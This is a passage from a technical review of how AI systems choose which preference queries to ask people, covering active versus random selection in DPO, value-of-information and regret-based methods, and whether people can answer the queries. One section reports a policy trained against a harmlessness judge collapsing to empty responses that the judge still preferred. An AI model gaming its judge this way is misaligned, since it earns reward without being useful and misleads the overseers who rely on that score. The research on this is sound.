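Oh and colleagues measured the win rate, which is how often the judge preferred the trained policy's response to one from the policy before DPO. They also measured the average change in accuracy on seven standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. This capability change shows whether a policy that does well with the judge has lost other abilities. They ran each method three times on each of 27 combinations of task, judge and policy. The table gives results for seven of these combinations.

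| Task | Judge | Policy | Win rate, random | Win rate, selected | Capability change, random | Capability change, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Beaver | Gemma-2B | 0.549 | 0.759 | −9.55 | +0.06 |
| Harmlessness | DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.737 | 0.965 | −11.54 | −0.88 |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.851 | 0.664 | +0.48 | +0.71 |
| Helpfulness | Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.925 | 0.720 | −1.56 | −0.36 |
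| Instructions | DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.807 | 0.439 | +1.11 | −9.42 |
| Instructions | Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.426 | 0.615 | −9.44 | −9.50 |
| Instructions | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.547 | 0.490 | +0.09 | +0.05 |

Oh and colleagues conclude that active selection brings little or no benefit, but random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of their 27 combinations. In 13 of those 17, its lead was larger than the standard deviation between runs for either method. Active selection led in the other ten, but by that much in only one. With judges from the GPT-5 family, random selection won all six comparisons. In the last row of the table, the policy trained on actively selected pairs won only 49% of the time against its own starting point, so training produced no improvement by that judge's assessment.

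Active selection was also slower. One cycle of choosing queries and updating the policy took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random selection, a ratio of 20.2, because active selection generates a larger pool of candidates and scores them. Three minutes of computing might be worth it if each answer takes an expert an hour, but only if the selected queries are more informative than random ones. The ratio is specific to this method. A system that already has 16 responses to each prompt can score them using small reward heads with little extra computation.

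### Did selection prevent collapse?

Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may make training more stable when a policy is fragile, even though it doesn't make training more efficient. When they trained Gemma-2B on harmlessness with the Beaver judge, its benchmark accuracy fell by an average of 9.55 points with randomly selected pairs and rose by 0.06 with actively selected pairs. With DeBERTa as the judge, it fell by 12.35 points with random selection and 0.39 with active selection.

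The runs behind the average of −9.55 differed widely. Their standard deviation is 15.90, which would be expected if one run out of three lost around 30 points and the other two lost almost nothing. Oh and colleagues describe such a collapse for the same policy and judge. The responses averaged 206 characters at the start and 4 after 300 steps, and by step 500 every sampled response was empty. The judge still preferred the empty responses to the originals more than 70% of the time, presumably because an empty response is harmless.

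The pattern doesn't hold across all the tasks. When Llama-3.2-3B learned to follow instructions with DeBERTa as the judge, the policy collapsed when trained on actively selected pairs but not when trained on random ones. With Skywork as the judge, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2B lost more than 9 points under both methods. Of the 27 combinations, six lost more than 9 points on average with random selection, and three did with active selection. Each of these averages may reflect a single failed run, and there were 81 runs of each method, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

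Oh and colleagues also say that the protective effect fades with stronger base models, such as Llama-3.2-3B. But on harmlessness with DeBERTa, that model lost 11.54 points with random selection and only 0.88 with active selection, a gap nearly as large as Gemma-2B's.

### What the losing selector measured

Oh and colleagues' selector did not measure epistemic uncertainty about the reward, although they describe it as based on uncertainty. Its first step selected for varied responses and its second for confident predictions, and neither selected for disagreement among plausible reward functions.

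The weights in the DPO update may explain why selection did worse than random. If the policy's implied rewards are mostly right, the pairs with the largest differences in implied reward get little weight, so training on them hardly changes the model. Random selection includes more pairs with small differences. Nobody has tested this explanation, but an easy test would be to reverse the second step and choose the pairs with the smallest differences.

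Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one selection method, that methods based on diversity might behave differently, and that their largest model has 7 billion parameters. Their experiment is strong evidence against this selector in online DPO. It is much weaker evidence about ensemble variance, which worked in the experiments of Asghari and colleagues.

Work on a related problem gives another reason to distrust output spread. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies models that learn mathematics when correct answers are expensive. The model writes several solutions to each problem and learns from the most common answer as if it were correct, unless the system obtains the true answer. Training collapses when too many of these guesses are wrong. In tests with three Qwen3 models, neither obtaining answers for random problems nor choosing problems by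 the distribution of the model's answers prevented this collapse.

Their most successful criterion was the difference between the training signal from the guess and the signal from the true answer. To compute each signal, the training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose the model writes eight solutions, of which five give one answer, two give another and one gives a third. There are four cases:

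- If the five are right, the guess was correct and the difference is zero.
- If none of the eight is right, the difference is 2.8.
- If the single solution is right, the difference is 4.9, because the guess rewards five wrong solutions and penalises the right one.
- If the two are right, the difference is 5.3, for the same reason.

The spread of answers is the same in all four cases, so output entropy can't show which true answers are worth obtaining. The ideal criterion requires knowing the true answer in advance, so Wang and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict it. With true answers for 20% of the problems, their method consistently did better than learning from guesses alone.

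### Which conditions separate gains from null results

A simple formula helps to organise the possible explanations. Suppose the queries in a pool differ in how much they would improve the system, with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the acquisition score has a correlation of $\rho$ with that improvement. If both are normally distributed, the query with the highest score out of $n$ beats a random query on average by

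$$\text{gain} = \rho\, m_n\, \sigma$$

Here $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.54 for ten queries and 2.51 for a hundred. If the correlation between score and improvement is 0.3, choosing the highest-scoring query gains 0.46 standard deviations with ten queries and 0.75 with a hundred. Choosing by score gains nothing if the score is unrelated to the improvement or if all queries are about equally useful, and it does worse than choosing at random if the correlation is negative.

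The quality of the uncertainty estimate determines $\rho$, and its effect has the most direct evidence. Dwaracherla and colleagues varied the size of their ensemble and found that double Thompson sampling improved with more members, up to about ten. Their comparison with the Boltzmann agent also supports the idea that better estimates help. Gleave and Irving's null result is consistent with this, since their ensemble's disagreement was only weakly related to its errors. Nobody has shown how good an estimate must be before choosing by uncertainty beats choosing at random.

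The size and richness of the pool affect $m_n$ and $\sigma$. Oh and colleagues suggest that responses from the current policy are already so informative that almost any pair will do, in other words that $\sigma$ is small. They didn't measure how much the pairs differed in value, so this is a conjecture. It also can't be the whole explanation, because Asghari and colleagues drew responses from the current policy too, and choosing among them by variance still helped. Neither group varied the number of responses while holding everything else fixed.

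Oh and colleagues also point to the strength of the prior, meaning how much the language model already knows before preference training. They argue that such training mainly adjusts the style of a capable model, so a varied random sample is enough. This is also a conjecture. The 9-billion-parameter model of Asghari and colleagues was larger than any Oh and colleagues tested and still benefited from active selection, so a strong prior doesn't rule out gains. But the two experiments used different scores, training methods and judges. A proper test would compare random and active selection on one model at several stages of pretraining.

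Learning curves give some evidence that the query budget affects the results. Infomax did best in the early rounds, while the percentage of queries that double Thompson sampling saved seemed to grow with the number of queries, though Dwaracherla and colleagues caution that their plots of this growth are not conclusive. A budget can also be too large to reveal a difference. In Ji and colleagues' DPO experiments, the baseline had almost stopped improving after half the labels, so a better choice of queries could improve little on it.

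It is still unknown how much of the gain depends on simulated answers. Both Google DeepMind experiments used simulators that exactly follow the Bradley-Terry model, which the reward models also assume. Muldrew and colleagues and Oh and colleagues used language models or reward models as judges. Real people may tire, misread a response or apply different standards from one query to the next, and they may answer badly when a query looks informative under the Bradley-Terry model. Experiments with human answers from existing datasets have given mixed results. Gleave and Irving found no gain, while *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* reports a substantial one. A more direct test would have the same people answer both randomly chosen and actively chosen queries about new responses, then compare the resulting models.

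## When does learning more about the reward fail to improve the policy?

Even with an accurate measure of uncertainty, a system can pick queries that don't help, because it may be unsure about something that doesn't affect what it should do. The six queries from the earlier example show this. Suppose the robot must choose between two plans. Plan X is worth 1 if reward function w1 or w3 is right, plan Y is worth 1 if w2 or w4 is right, and each is worth 0 otherwise. The four reward functions are equally likely, so both plans start with an expected value of 0.5.

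As before, if the person picks the first option in query B, w1 and w2 rise to 47.5% each, and w3 and w4 fall to 2.5% each. Plan X is still worth 0.475 + 0.025 = 0.5, and so is plan Y. Query F reveals less about the reward, but it separates w1 and w3 from w2 and w4. If the person picks the first option, w1 and w3 rise to 40% each and plan X is worth 0.8; if they pick the second, plan Y is worth 0.8.

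The next table sets the improvement from each query beside its information gain and the ceiling that Pinsker's inequality puts on the improvement.

| Query | Information gain (bits) | Ceiling | Actual improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.714 | 0.497 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.154 | 0.231 | 0.100 |
| E | 0.254 | 0.297 | 0.123 |
| F | 0.278 | 0.310 | 0.300 |

B has the highest information gain and the highest ceiling but no value, while F's value is within about 0.01 of its ceiling. This wouldn't matter if the robot could get unlimited answers, because it would eventually resolve every uncertainty, including the relevant ones. But when it can get only a few answers, each one spent on a query like B is one fewer for queries like F.

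### Scoring the improvement itself

The last column of the table is the expected value of information, and a system can use it directly as its acquisition function. For each candidate query, the system

1. predicts how likely each answer is,
2. works out the posterior after each answer,
3. finds the plan with the highest expected value under each posterior, and
4. averages those values over the answers and subtracts the expected value of the plan that is best now.

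The third step takes the most computation. It is trivial with two plans, but for a robot it can require training a new policy for every possible answer to every candidate query.

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, used a score of this kind early on. They wanted a competent policy and treated an accurate reward as only a means to it. Their robot demonstrates one policy at a time, and an expert ranks the new demonstration against the best one so far. If the expert makes no mistakes, the score for showing a new behaviour $x$ when the best so far is $x^*$ is

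$$\mathbb{E}_w\big[\max(\langle w, x\rangle,\ \langle w, x^*\rangle)\big]$$

where $\langle w, x\rangle$ is the value of the behaviour under weights $w$. Suppose the best behaviour so far is worth 5 under both of two equally likely reward functions. A safe candidate worth 6 under both scores 6. A risky one worth 9 under one and 1 under the other scores (9 + 5)/2 = 7, although its average value is only 5, because the expert will reject it if it turns out badly. Akrour and colleagues had to approximate the score for policies represented by neural networks. They report that a couple of dozen rankings were enough to learn a competent policy on two test problems, a car that must climb a hill and a simulated cancer treatment.

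Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, avoid retraining by doing the work in advance. Before the robot meets its user, they train a value function $Q(s,a;\omega)$ for a whole family of tasks. It gives the total future reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ if the user's task is $\omega$. While the robot is running, it maintains a posterior over tasks and, at each moment, considers asking the user to choose between two actions. The value of the query is

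$$\text{EVOI} = \sum_i P(\text{answer } i)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,a;\omega)\mid \text{answer } i\big] \;-\; \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,a;\omega)\big]$$

The robot asks the query with the highest value, but only if that value exceeds a threshold. (The published formula puts each maximum inside the average over tasks. Taken literally, it gives zero for every query, because averaging over the answers restores the original beliefs. The accompanying text describes the version shown here.)

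Suppose a car is stuck behind a slower one, and its passenger is equally likely to be impatient or cautious. Overtaking has a reward of 10 if the passenger is impatient and 0 if cautious, while slowing down has a reward of 4 if impatient and 6 if cautious. If the car doesn't ask which type the passenger is, either action has an expected reward of 5. If it asks and gets a reliable answer, it can overtake for an impatient passenger and slow down for a cautious one. The expected reward is then 8, the average of 10 and 6, so the query is worth 3. On an empty road, both types of passenger would want the car to continue, so the same query would be worth nothing, even though the passenger's type is just as uncertain.

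Myers and colleagues tested this in a driving simulation with 22 people. One baseline made queries at random moments, and another made them whenever the value of the best action was highly uncertain. Both offered the two actions with the highest expected value.

| Measure | Expected value of information | Uncertainty | Random timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 8.24 | 10.33 | 8.81 |
| Repeats of the previous question | 0.00 | 8.51 | 1.03 |
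| Deviation from preferred speed (%) | 7.94 | 14.7 | 11.3 |
| "Asked at important decision points" (out of 7) | 5.32 | 4.00 | 4.23 |

The uncertainty baseline was weak because most of its queries repeated the previous one. Uncertainty determined when the baseline made a query but not which query it made, so it could keep repeating a query whose answer didn't reduce the uncertainty. A baseline that chose the pair of actions by information gain would have been a harder test.

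The calculation also covers only the next answer. If plan X were right under w1 and w4, and plan Y under w2 and w3, neither B nor F would have any value alone. Asking both would raise the expected value from 0.5 to 0.77, because together the answers usually identify one reward function. A system with a threshold above zero would ask neither, while a system that maximised information gain would ask B and then F. Myers and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They argue that a second approximation, averaging the value functions, partly offsets it by treating the robot as if it will know the task from the next step on.

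Planning further ahead is hard even in simple problems. In a multi-armed bandit, an agent repeatedly picks one of a few options with unknown payoffs. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) studies a version in which the agent incurs a penalty to see each reward, and describes computing the long-term value of that information as intractable.

### Comparing plans that could be best

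A system can avoid much of this calculation by asking only about plans that some plausible reward function rates as best. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, show why this is a smaller problem than learning the reward. They drew 3,000 random sets of weights for a driving task and found the best path for each. Many different weights led to nearly the same driving, so the errors in the paths clustered around a few values even though the errors in the weights were spread evenly.

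Their method scores a pair of reward functions by how costly it would be to confuse them. Let $P$ be the best path under weights $w_P$, and $Q$ the best path under $w_Q$. If $c(P, w_Q)$ is the cost of path $P$ to a user with weights $w_Q$, the regret is the ratio

$$r(w_P, w_Q) = \frac{c(P, w_Q)}{c(Q, w_Q)}$$

A path with a cost of 30 has a regret of 1.5 when the best possible path has a cost of 20. The method adds the regrets in both directions, multiplies the sum by the probabilities of the two reward functions, and shows the user the pair of paths with the highest result. After the user answers, it updates the probabilities and repeats the search.

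Ellis and colleagues restate the score using differences in reward instead of ratios of costs, which makes it easy to apply to the two plans. Confusing w1 with w3 loses no reward, since X is best under both, so that pair scores zero. Mistaking w1 for w2, or w2 for w1, loses a reward of 1, so that pair scores 2 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 0.125. The system would therefore show the person plans X and Y and ask which is better.

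Wilde and colleagues compared maximum regret with information gain over ten queries, using simulated users and 200 repetitions. On a driving task with four features, the two methods did about equally well. On a version with more features, maximum regret brought the median error in the path close to zero by the eighth query, while information gain still had a median error of about 5% after ten.

The clearest comparison used a mobile robot that had to cross a building with 18 areas its user might like or dislike. Maximum regret and information gain chose from the same precomputed paths. Maximum regret found the best path in nearly all trials after five queries. With information gain, the median error reached zero only at the eighth query, when the mean error was still about 15%. The two methods learned the weights equally badly, so the difference in behaviour can't have come from more accurate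 weights.

A practical drawback of maximum regret is that it needs an optimal path for every sampled reward function. Wilde and colleagues precomputed 200 such paths for the driving tasks, which gave 40,000 possible pairs. Their numerical solver sometimes returned poor paths, so they compared each result with a stored collection and kept the best path. The method's queries are also limited to complete behaviours that are optimal under some reward function, even if a question about a single moment would provide the needed information.

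### Information about the difference between two plans

Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL), the method that Lindner and colleagues illustrated with the food-collecting robot, separates the plans from the queries. It first finds the choice between plans that is most uncertain, then looks for any query that would help to make it. Each round has three steps:

1. Sample several reward functions from the posterior and find a good policy for each. These are the candidate policies.
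2. Pick the two candidates whose difference in total reward is most uncertain.
3. Ask the query with the highest information gain about that difference.

The method measures uncertainty about the difference in reward between policies, not about which policy is best. Two policies with nearly equal rewards may be impossible to rank, but choosing the worse one loses little reward, so the method doesn't use queries to compare them.

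For a Gaussian belief about the reward, the calculation is exact. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be vectors that record how often each policy visits each state, and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the states' rewards. The variance of the difference in total reward is

$$(f_1 - f_2)^{\top}\,\Sigma\,(f_1 - f_2)$$

and the best query is the one that leaves the smallest variance. Suppose one of the robot's two routes adds an apple and the other adds corn, and the reward of each food is independent with a variance of 1. The difference between the routes has a variance of 2. An exact rating of the apple reduces it to 1, and a rating of the corn then reduces it to 0. The cherry lies on both routes, so its entries in $f_1 - f_2$ cancel, and rating it leaves the variance at 2.

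The third step leaves query B with zero bits about the difference between plans X and Y, D with 0.029 of its 0.154 bits, E with 0.114 of its 0.254, and F with all 0.278. This ranks the queries in the same order as the expected value of information.

Lindner and colleagues tested the Gaussian version on two simulated robots that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. After 20 ratings of short clips, they measured regret, defined here as the total reward lost compared with training on the true reward.

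| Method | Regret, swimming robot | Regret, four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the whole reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL, candidate policies updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, candidate policies updated once | 7.6 | 12 |

Information gain did slightly worse than random selection on both robots. It spread its queries along the whole corridor, while IDRL first queried clips near the starting point and then clips further along as the policy improved. For the swimmer, IDRL's policy was much better, although the reward it learned was not necessarily more accurate overall. Lindner and colleagues designed the corridor task because the usual ones were too easy for a Gaussian model. Its layout suits a method that concentrates on a small part of the space. On the simpler driving task from earlier work, IDRL was only slightly ahead of information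 gain.

Expected policy divergence ranks queries by how much the answer would change the policy, but a large change may improve the policy only slightly. This method did worse than information-directed reward learning (IDRL) in small grid worlds where the robot had to find the most valuable object.

For larger problems, Lindner and colleagues used a neural network with a Laplace approximation on the last layer and kept three candidate policies in training. With 1,400 simulated comparisons, IDRL learned faster on average over eight standard robot tasks, but the results varied by task. It was clearly ahead on a hopping robot, about level on a walking one, and behind random selection on HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal.

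Some of IDRL's improvement came from its candidate pool, which also included clips from its candidate policies. The other methods didn't have these clips. Removing them usually worsened IDRL's results but improved them on the swimmer.

### Deciding which differences in the reward matter

All these methods learn what one task requires, so the resulting reward may not work well for another. Wilde and colleagues found that a reward that worked well in one driving scenario usually worked well in others, with a correlation of 0.92 between the errors. They found no correlation for the mobile robot, where each feature concerned one area of the building. Learning which corridors the robot should avoid between two rooms gives little information about the route between two others. Lindner and colleagues also note that IDRL may not be the best way to learn a reward that generalises.

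Ellis and colleagues therefore let the designer decide which differences matter. Two reward functions can have different weights and still be equivalent for a given purpose, for instance if one is simply twice the other and the aim is to find the best policy. The designer supplies a function $f(w,w')$ that measures how similar two reward functions are for the intended use. Ideally, the system would ask the query that is expected to bring the learned reward closest to the true one. Since it doesn't know the true reward, it uses a second draw from the posterior instead. The score becomes the expected similarity, after the answer, of two reward functions drawn from the posterior:

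$$\sum_{q} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{w,w'}\big[P(q\mid w)\,P(q\mid w')\,f(w,w')\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[P(q\mid w)\big]}$$

This expression saves a lot of computation because every average in it uses the system's beliefs from before the answer. The system can therefore sample reward functions once and reuse them for all the candidate queries. The similarities don't depend on the query either, so the system computes them only once per round.

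For the two plans, let $f$ be 1 if two reward functions favour the same plan and 0 otherwise. Before any query, two draws agree half the time, a score of 0.5. Query B leaves the score unchanged, D raises it to 0.52, E to 0.565, and F to 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If the designer wanted to predict people's choices exactly instead of choosing between the two plans, a different $f$ would count what B reveals. Information gain is the special case in which $f$ is the logarithm of the posterior probability of $w$.

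Ellis and colleagues tried three definitions of similarity:

- Log-likelihood: the two reward functions predict the same answers to a reference set of comparisons.
- EPIC distance: the two differ only in ways that leave the optimal policy unchanged.
- Rho-projection: the two give the same probabilities to a reference set of trajectories, if a person picks better trajectories exponentially more often.

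The reference set can come from the setting where the system will use the reward. In one experiment, a simulated Sawyer robot arm asked where a patient wanted a spoon, but the learned reward had to work for a different arm, the Jaco. In another, the system asked about the quality of comments in a Reddit forum for veterinary questions, and the researchers tested the reward on a philosophy forum. The new scores beat information gain in both experiments and in a synthetic one with 15 features. Ellis and colleagues report improvements of up to 85%.

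The experiments used real comments, but a program answered the queries in place of people. Its views on writing quality were randomly drawn weights on features such as readability and sentiment. The experiments also measured success by the same definitions of similarity that the scores were built to improve. They didn't include training a policy on the learned rewards, so they don't show how much better the resulting behaviour would have been.

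*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) takes a related approach but does not average over a posterior. It defines the information gain of feedback relative to a chosen target and recommends the feedback with the largest worst-case gain. This protects against an answer that yields little gain but does not account for how improbable that answer may be.

Ellis and colleagues left large neural networks to later work because computing their score requires samples from the posterior. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) addresses this with PreferenceEKF, which samples neural reward models efficiently enough to compute scores such as information gain. The same samples could in principle be used to compute the averages that Ellis and colleagues need.

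### Asking about current behaviour

A remedy that takes much less computation is to change the pool of candidate queries instead of the score used to rank them. If the system asks only about the current policy's behavior, the answers will at least concern situations that the policy encounters.

PEBBLE, a popular method for learning from preferences, draws its queries from the replay buffer, which stores all the past experience that the policy learns from. This includes clips from long before the policy became competent. In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) found that when PEBBLE selected clips by disagreement between reward models, it mostly chose ones that the current policy was unlikely to produce. They instead drew pairs at random from the most recent trajectories, usually the last ten. This requires only one reward model,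 because random selection doesn't use disagreement.

Changing only PEBBLE's query selection improved performance considerably on three simulated walking and running tasks. The full method, QPA, also trains the policy more often on recent experience and cuts each labelled clip into many shorter ones. The next table gives its average scores on four tasks, with a program answering the queries.

| Task | Answers | PEBBLE | QPA | Training on the true reward |
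|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 100 | 389 | 803 | 949 |
| Cheetah, running | 100 | 521 | 653 | 812 |
| Four-legged robot, running | 1,000 | 410 | 496 | 660 |
| Humanoid, standing | 10,000 | 385 | 467 | 503 |

The queries account for only part of each difference. Some results on robot-arm tasks were also too variable to show which method was better. For example, the success rate for opening a drawer was 65% with QPA and 58% with PEBBLE, but both standard deviations were above 40 points. QPA also did better in a smaller test that used 100 answers from two members of the research team.

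The comparison changes both the selection rule and the pool of behaviour it draws from. PEBBLE ranked the whole history by disagreement, while Hu and colleagues drew at random from recent behaviour. In a toy navigation task with eight queries, random selection from recent behaviour also beat random selection from the whole history, which suggests that the pool caused the improvement. The comparison did not include disagreement applied to the recent pool, which could do better than either method.

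Hu and colleagues give a simple argument for restricting the pool. If the learned reward is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$ on average over the situations the policy visits, then its estimate of the policy's total future reward is wrong by at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

plus whatever error comes from the reinforcement learning algorithm itself. The discount factor $\gamma$ determines how much later rewards count. At the value of 0.99 used in the experiments, an average error of 0.01 per step could add up to an error of 1. Mistakes about situations that the policy never reaches don't appear in the bound. In some tasks, policies trained with QPA even learned faster at first than policies trained on the true reward. Hu and colleagues suggest that the learned reward captured longer-term consequences that the step-by-step true reward did not.

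The policy's behaviour changes during training, so the system has to keep asking about new behaviour. Not doing so may explain the endless volleys in Pong that Christiano and colleagues saw when they gathered every label at the start. An untrained policy misses most balls, so the reward model presumably learned from the early clips that missing is bad but had few examples of winning a point. Later clips would have shown long volleys, and people could have said they preferred a winning shot.

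### Better behaviour that the policy hasn't reached

On-policy queries can fail to reveal a better policy. Suppose a robot clears a table one plate at a time, but its owner would much prefer it to use a tray. The robot can ask hundreds of questions about carrying plates without learning this. The bound doesn't help, because it concerns only how accurately the system judges its current policy.

Hu and colleagues answer that the reinforcement learning algorithm, rather than the queries, should find new behaviour. Their algorithm rewards the policy for varying its actions, and removing that bonus made the results worse. Once the policy finds a new behaviour, that behaviour enters the recent pool, where people can judge it. Performance also fell when they drew 20% or 50% of the queries from the whole replay buffer.

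That last experiment only partly addresses the objection, because the replay buffer contains behavior from earlier, mostly worse policies, and drawing from it doesn't show people anything the robot has never tried. The exploration bonus also helps little with the tray, because picking up a tray and loading it takes many coordinated steps that random variation is unlikely to produce.

Another approach, proposed in *How to Query Human Feedback Efficiently in RL?*, is to gather varied trajectories before requesting any human feedback. According to the paper's theoretical analysis, this takes fewer answers than earlier methods to learn the best policy if the reward is linear in known features. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) selects pairs from existing data by disagreement or information gain, also without new behaviour from the current policy.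 Both approaches are compatible with the Pong result, because labels gathered at the start may be enough if the clips already include the behaviour that a good policy will need, even though they fail if the early clips show only a beginner.

As a compromise, IDRL uses candidate policies that are each close to the best under some plausible reward function, so their clips can show behaviour that the current policy avoids but that might be better. If one of the sampled reward functions favoured trays, the robot could learn to use a tray in simulation and ask about it. This works only if the robot can practise easily without its owner, which Lindner and colleagues list as an assumption.

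### What the remedies cost

The remedies differ more in computing cost than in purpose, and most have only been tested on small problems.

| Method | Extra computation | Where it has worked |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of information (Myers and colleagues) | value functions trained in advance for a family of tasks | driving with five actions and 22 people; pushing an object, in simulation and with a real robot arm |
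| Maximum regret | an optimal path for every sampled reward function | simulated users, up to 19 features |
| IDRL | several candidate policies trained alongside the main one | most of eight simulated robot tasks |
| Similarity score (Ellis and colleagues) | similarity of every pair of sampled reward functions | simulated answers, with up to 15 features |
| Recent behaviour only | none | nine simulated robot tasks, one of them also with human answers |

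In the corridor experiments, IDRL took about 40 hours, compared with two or three for the simpler scores. Updating the candidate policies only once reduced this to 20 hours for the swimmer and 10 for the four-legged robot, but produced a worse policy. The neural-network version took about 80 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 20 for the others.

Finding the best behaviour under a new reward function requires planning or training for a robot, but usually takes much less computation for a language model. Once the model has written 16 or 100 responses to a prompt, the reward function can score them, and the highest-scoring one approximates the best response. Double Thompson sampling does this for two reward functions drawn from the ensemble and queries a comparison between the two top-scoring responses. Much like maximum regret and IDRL, it therefore compares two plausible optima.

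## Will the person be able to answer the question?

Two plans that could each be the best may look the same to the person choosing between them, who will then answer almost at random. Acquisition functions that favour unpredictable answers are especially likely to select such questions, because random answers are the hardest to predict.

Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a household robot learning how fast to reach for plates. At first, every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be the owner's ideal. A robot that tries to halve the possibilities shows the owner one reach at 4.9 m/s and another at 5.1 m/s. A reliable answer would rule out half the range, but the owner can't tell the two speeds apart.

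Suppose the reward falls by one point for each metre per second away from the ideal speed. The two reaches differ by at most 0.2 points, so the owner picks the better one at most 55% of the time, and the information gain is 0.007 bits. If the robot instead compares 2.5 m/s with 7.5 m/s, the owner's choice is just as hard to predict. But an owner whose ideal speed is outside that range will pick the better one 99% of the time, and the information gain is 0.74 bits. Predictive entropy and volume removal give both pairs the maximum score. Information gain is higher for the second pair because it subtracts the noise expected in the answer.

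This correction is only partial. The subtracted term is an average over all the reward functions that remain plausible, so a query can score well and still be hard for the person answering it. For example, an owner whose ideal speed is 5 m/s would find 2.5 m/s and 7.5 m/s equally bad. The calculation also assumes that difficulty depends only on the difference in reward, but two long essays may differ greatly in quality and still take an hour to compare.

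### Did people find the queries easier?

Bıyık and colleagues tested the two scores on people. Fifteen participants answered queries about simulated driving and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 answered queries about a real Fetch robot, which has one arm on a wheeled base. Participants first ranked the features of the task, to encourage them to answer consistently. In each experiment, they answered 30 queries in random order, 15 chosen by volume removal and 15 by information gain, without knowing which method had chosen each one. After every query, they rated from 1 to 7 how easy it was to choose and said whether they could tell the options apart.

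Participants found the information-gain queries easier in all three experiments (p < 0.005). Volume removal produced several pairs that they couldn't tell apart, which information gain avoided, and this difference was significant for driving and tossing. At the end of the two simulated tasks, participants compared the behaviour from each learned reward and preferred the behaviour learned with information gain (p < 0.05).

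Unlike the user study, the simulations included a random baseline, and the researchers could count wrong answers because they knew the true reward. Information gain led to far fewer wrong answers than volume removal but only slightly fewer than random selection, so its main advantage is avoiding the hard queries that volume removal favors. The reduction in wrong answers was largest in the early queries, when a mistake can affect many later choices.

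### Simpler comparisons and fewer changes of subject

A designer can also add ease to the score directly. Bıyık and colleagues subtracted a penalty that is low when the two options differ mainly in one feature. In its simplest form, the penalty falls by the largest feature difference and rises by the second largest. It drops by 2.5 for a pair that differs by 3 units in speed and 0.5 in care with the glasses, but doesn't drop for a pair that differs by 3 in both. The researchers tested this penalty only on simulated users, so the results don't show whether people find such pairs easier.

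How easily a person can answer a query also depends on the previous query. Racca, Oulasvirta and Kyrki (2019), in *Teacher-Aware Active Robot Learning*, argue that choosing queries purely for the robot's benefit can slow people down or cause more errors. They compared three strategies with 26 people teaching a NAO, a small humanoid robot. One was uncertainty sampling. Another tried to minimise the teacher's workload by keeping consecutive queries similar. The third was a hybrid, which they judged a good compromise between the robot's learning and the workload people experienced. A dissertation that includes the study, *Teacher-Learner Interaction for Robot Active Learning* (2020), reports that the choice of strategy affected error rates and response times as well as workload.

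Similar queries tend to repeat each other, and a repeated query provides much less information. Staying on one subject is therefore worthwhile only if it saves enough time or prevents enough errors to make up for the lost information.

People may also draw conclusions from the questions themselves. *Here's What I've Learned* (2021) points out that questions chosen to optimise learning are often misleading or confusing, and it treats the exchange as two-way communication. For example, an owner whose robot keeps asking about speed might assume it has already learned to be careful with the glasses.

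### "Equal" and "cannot compare"

If a person must pick one of two clips that seem equally good, the training data records a win for a clip picked at random. Participants in the user study had to pick one. Christiano and colleagues offered two more answers, each with a different effect on the data.

The answer "equal" counts as half a win for each clip. If $p$ is the model's predicted probability that the first clip wins, the penalty is

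$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln p - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-p)$$

The penalty is lowest at $p = 0.5$, where it is 0.69. If the model gives one clip a 73% chance of being preferred, the penalty is 0.81, and training moves the two rewards closer together.

If the person answers "cannot compare", Christiano and colleagues leave the pair of clips out of the training data. "Cannot compare" and "equal" should be separate answers, because someone who clicks "equal" when they can't see what is happening trains the model to rate the clips as equally good. However, the reward models' predictions for a discarded pair still differ, so selecting queries by disagreement will keep producing similar pairs, even if the pair itself is removed from the pool.

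Bıyık and colleagues included "about equal" in the choice model itself. They added a parameter $\delta$, the smallest difference in reward that a person can notice:

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\delta-(r_A-r_B)}}, \qquad P(\text{equal}) = (e^{2\delta}-1)\,P(A)\,P(B)$$

The table shows the predictions for $\delta = 1$ (the value in their main simulations) and the error rate when the person has to pick a clip.

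| Difference in reward | Picks the better clip | Picks the worse clip | "About equal" | Picks the worse clip if forced to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 12% | 38% | 27% |
| 3 | 88% | 2% | 10% | 5% |

The "about equal" option reduces errors, and choosing it is also informative, because users are much more likely to do so when the difference is small. To separate these benefits, Bıyık and colleagues ran the simulations again and discarded the "about equal" answers. Keeping them sped up learning on three of the four tasks and made little difference on the fourth. In another test, each simulated user had a different $\delta$, which the system had to learn. The option still helped, though less than when the system knew $\delta$.

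### How much noise to assume

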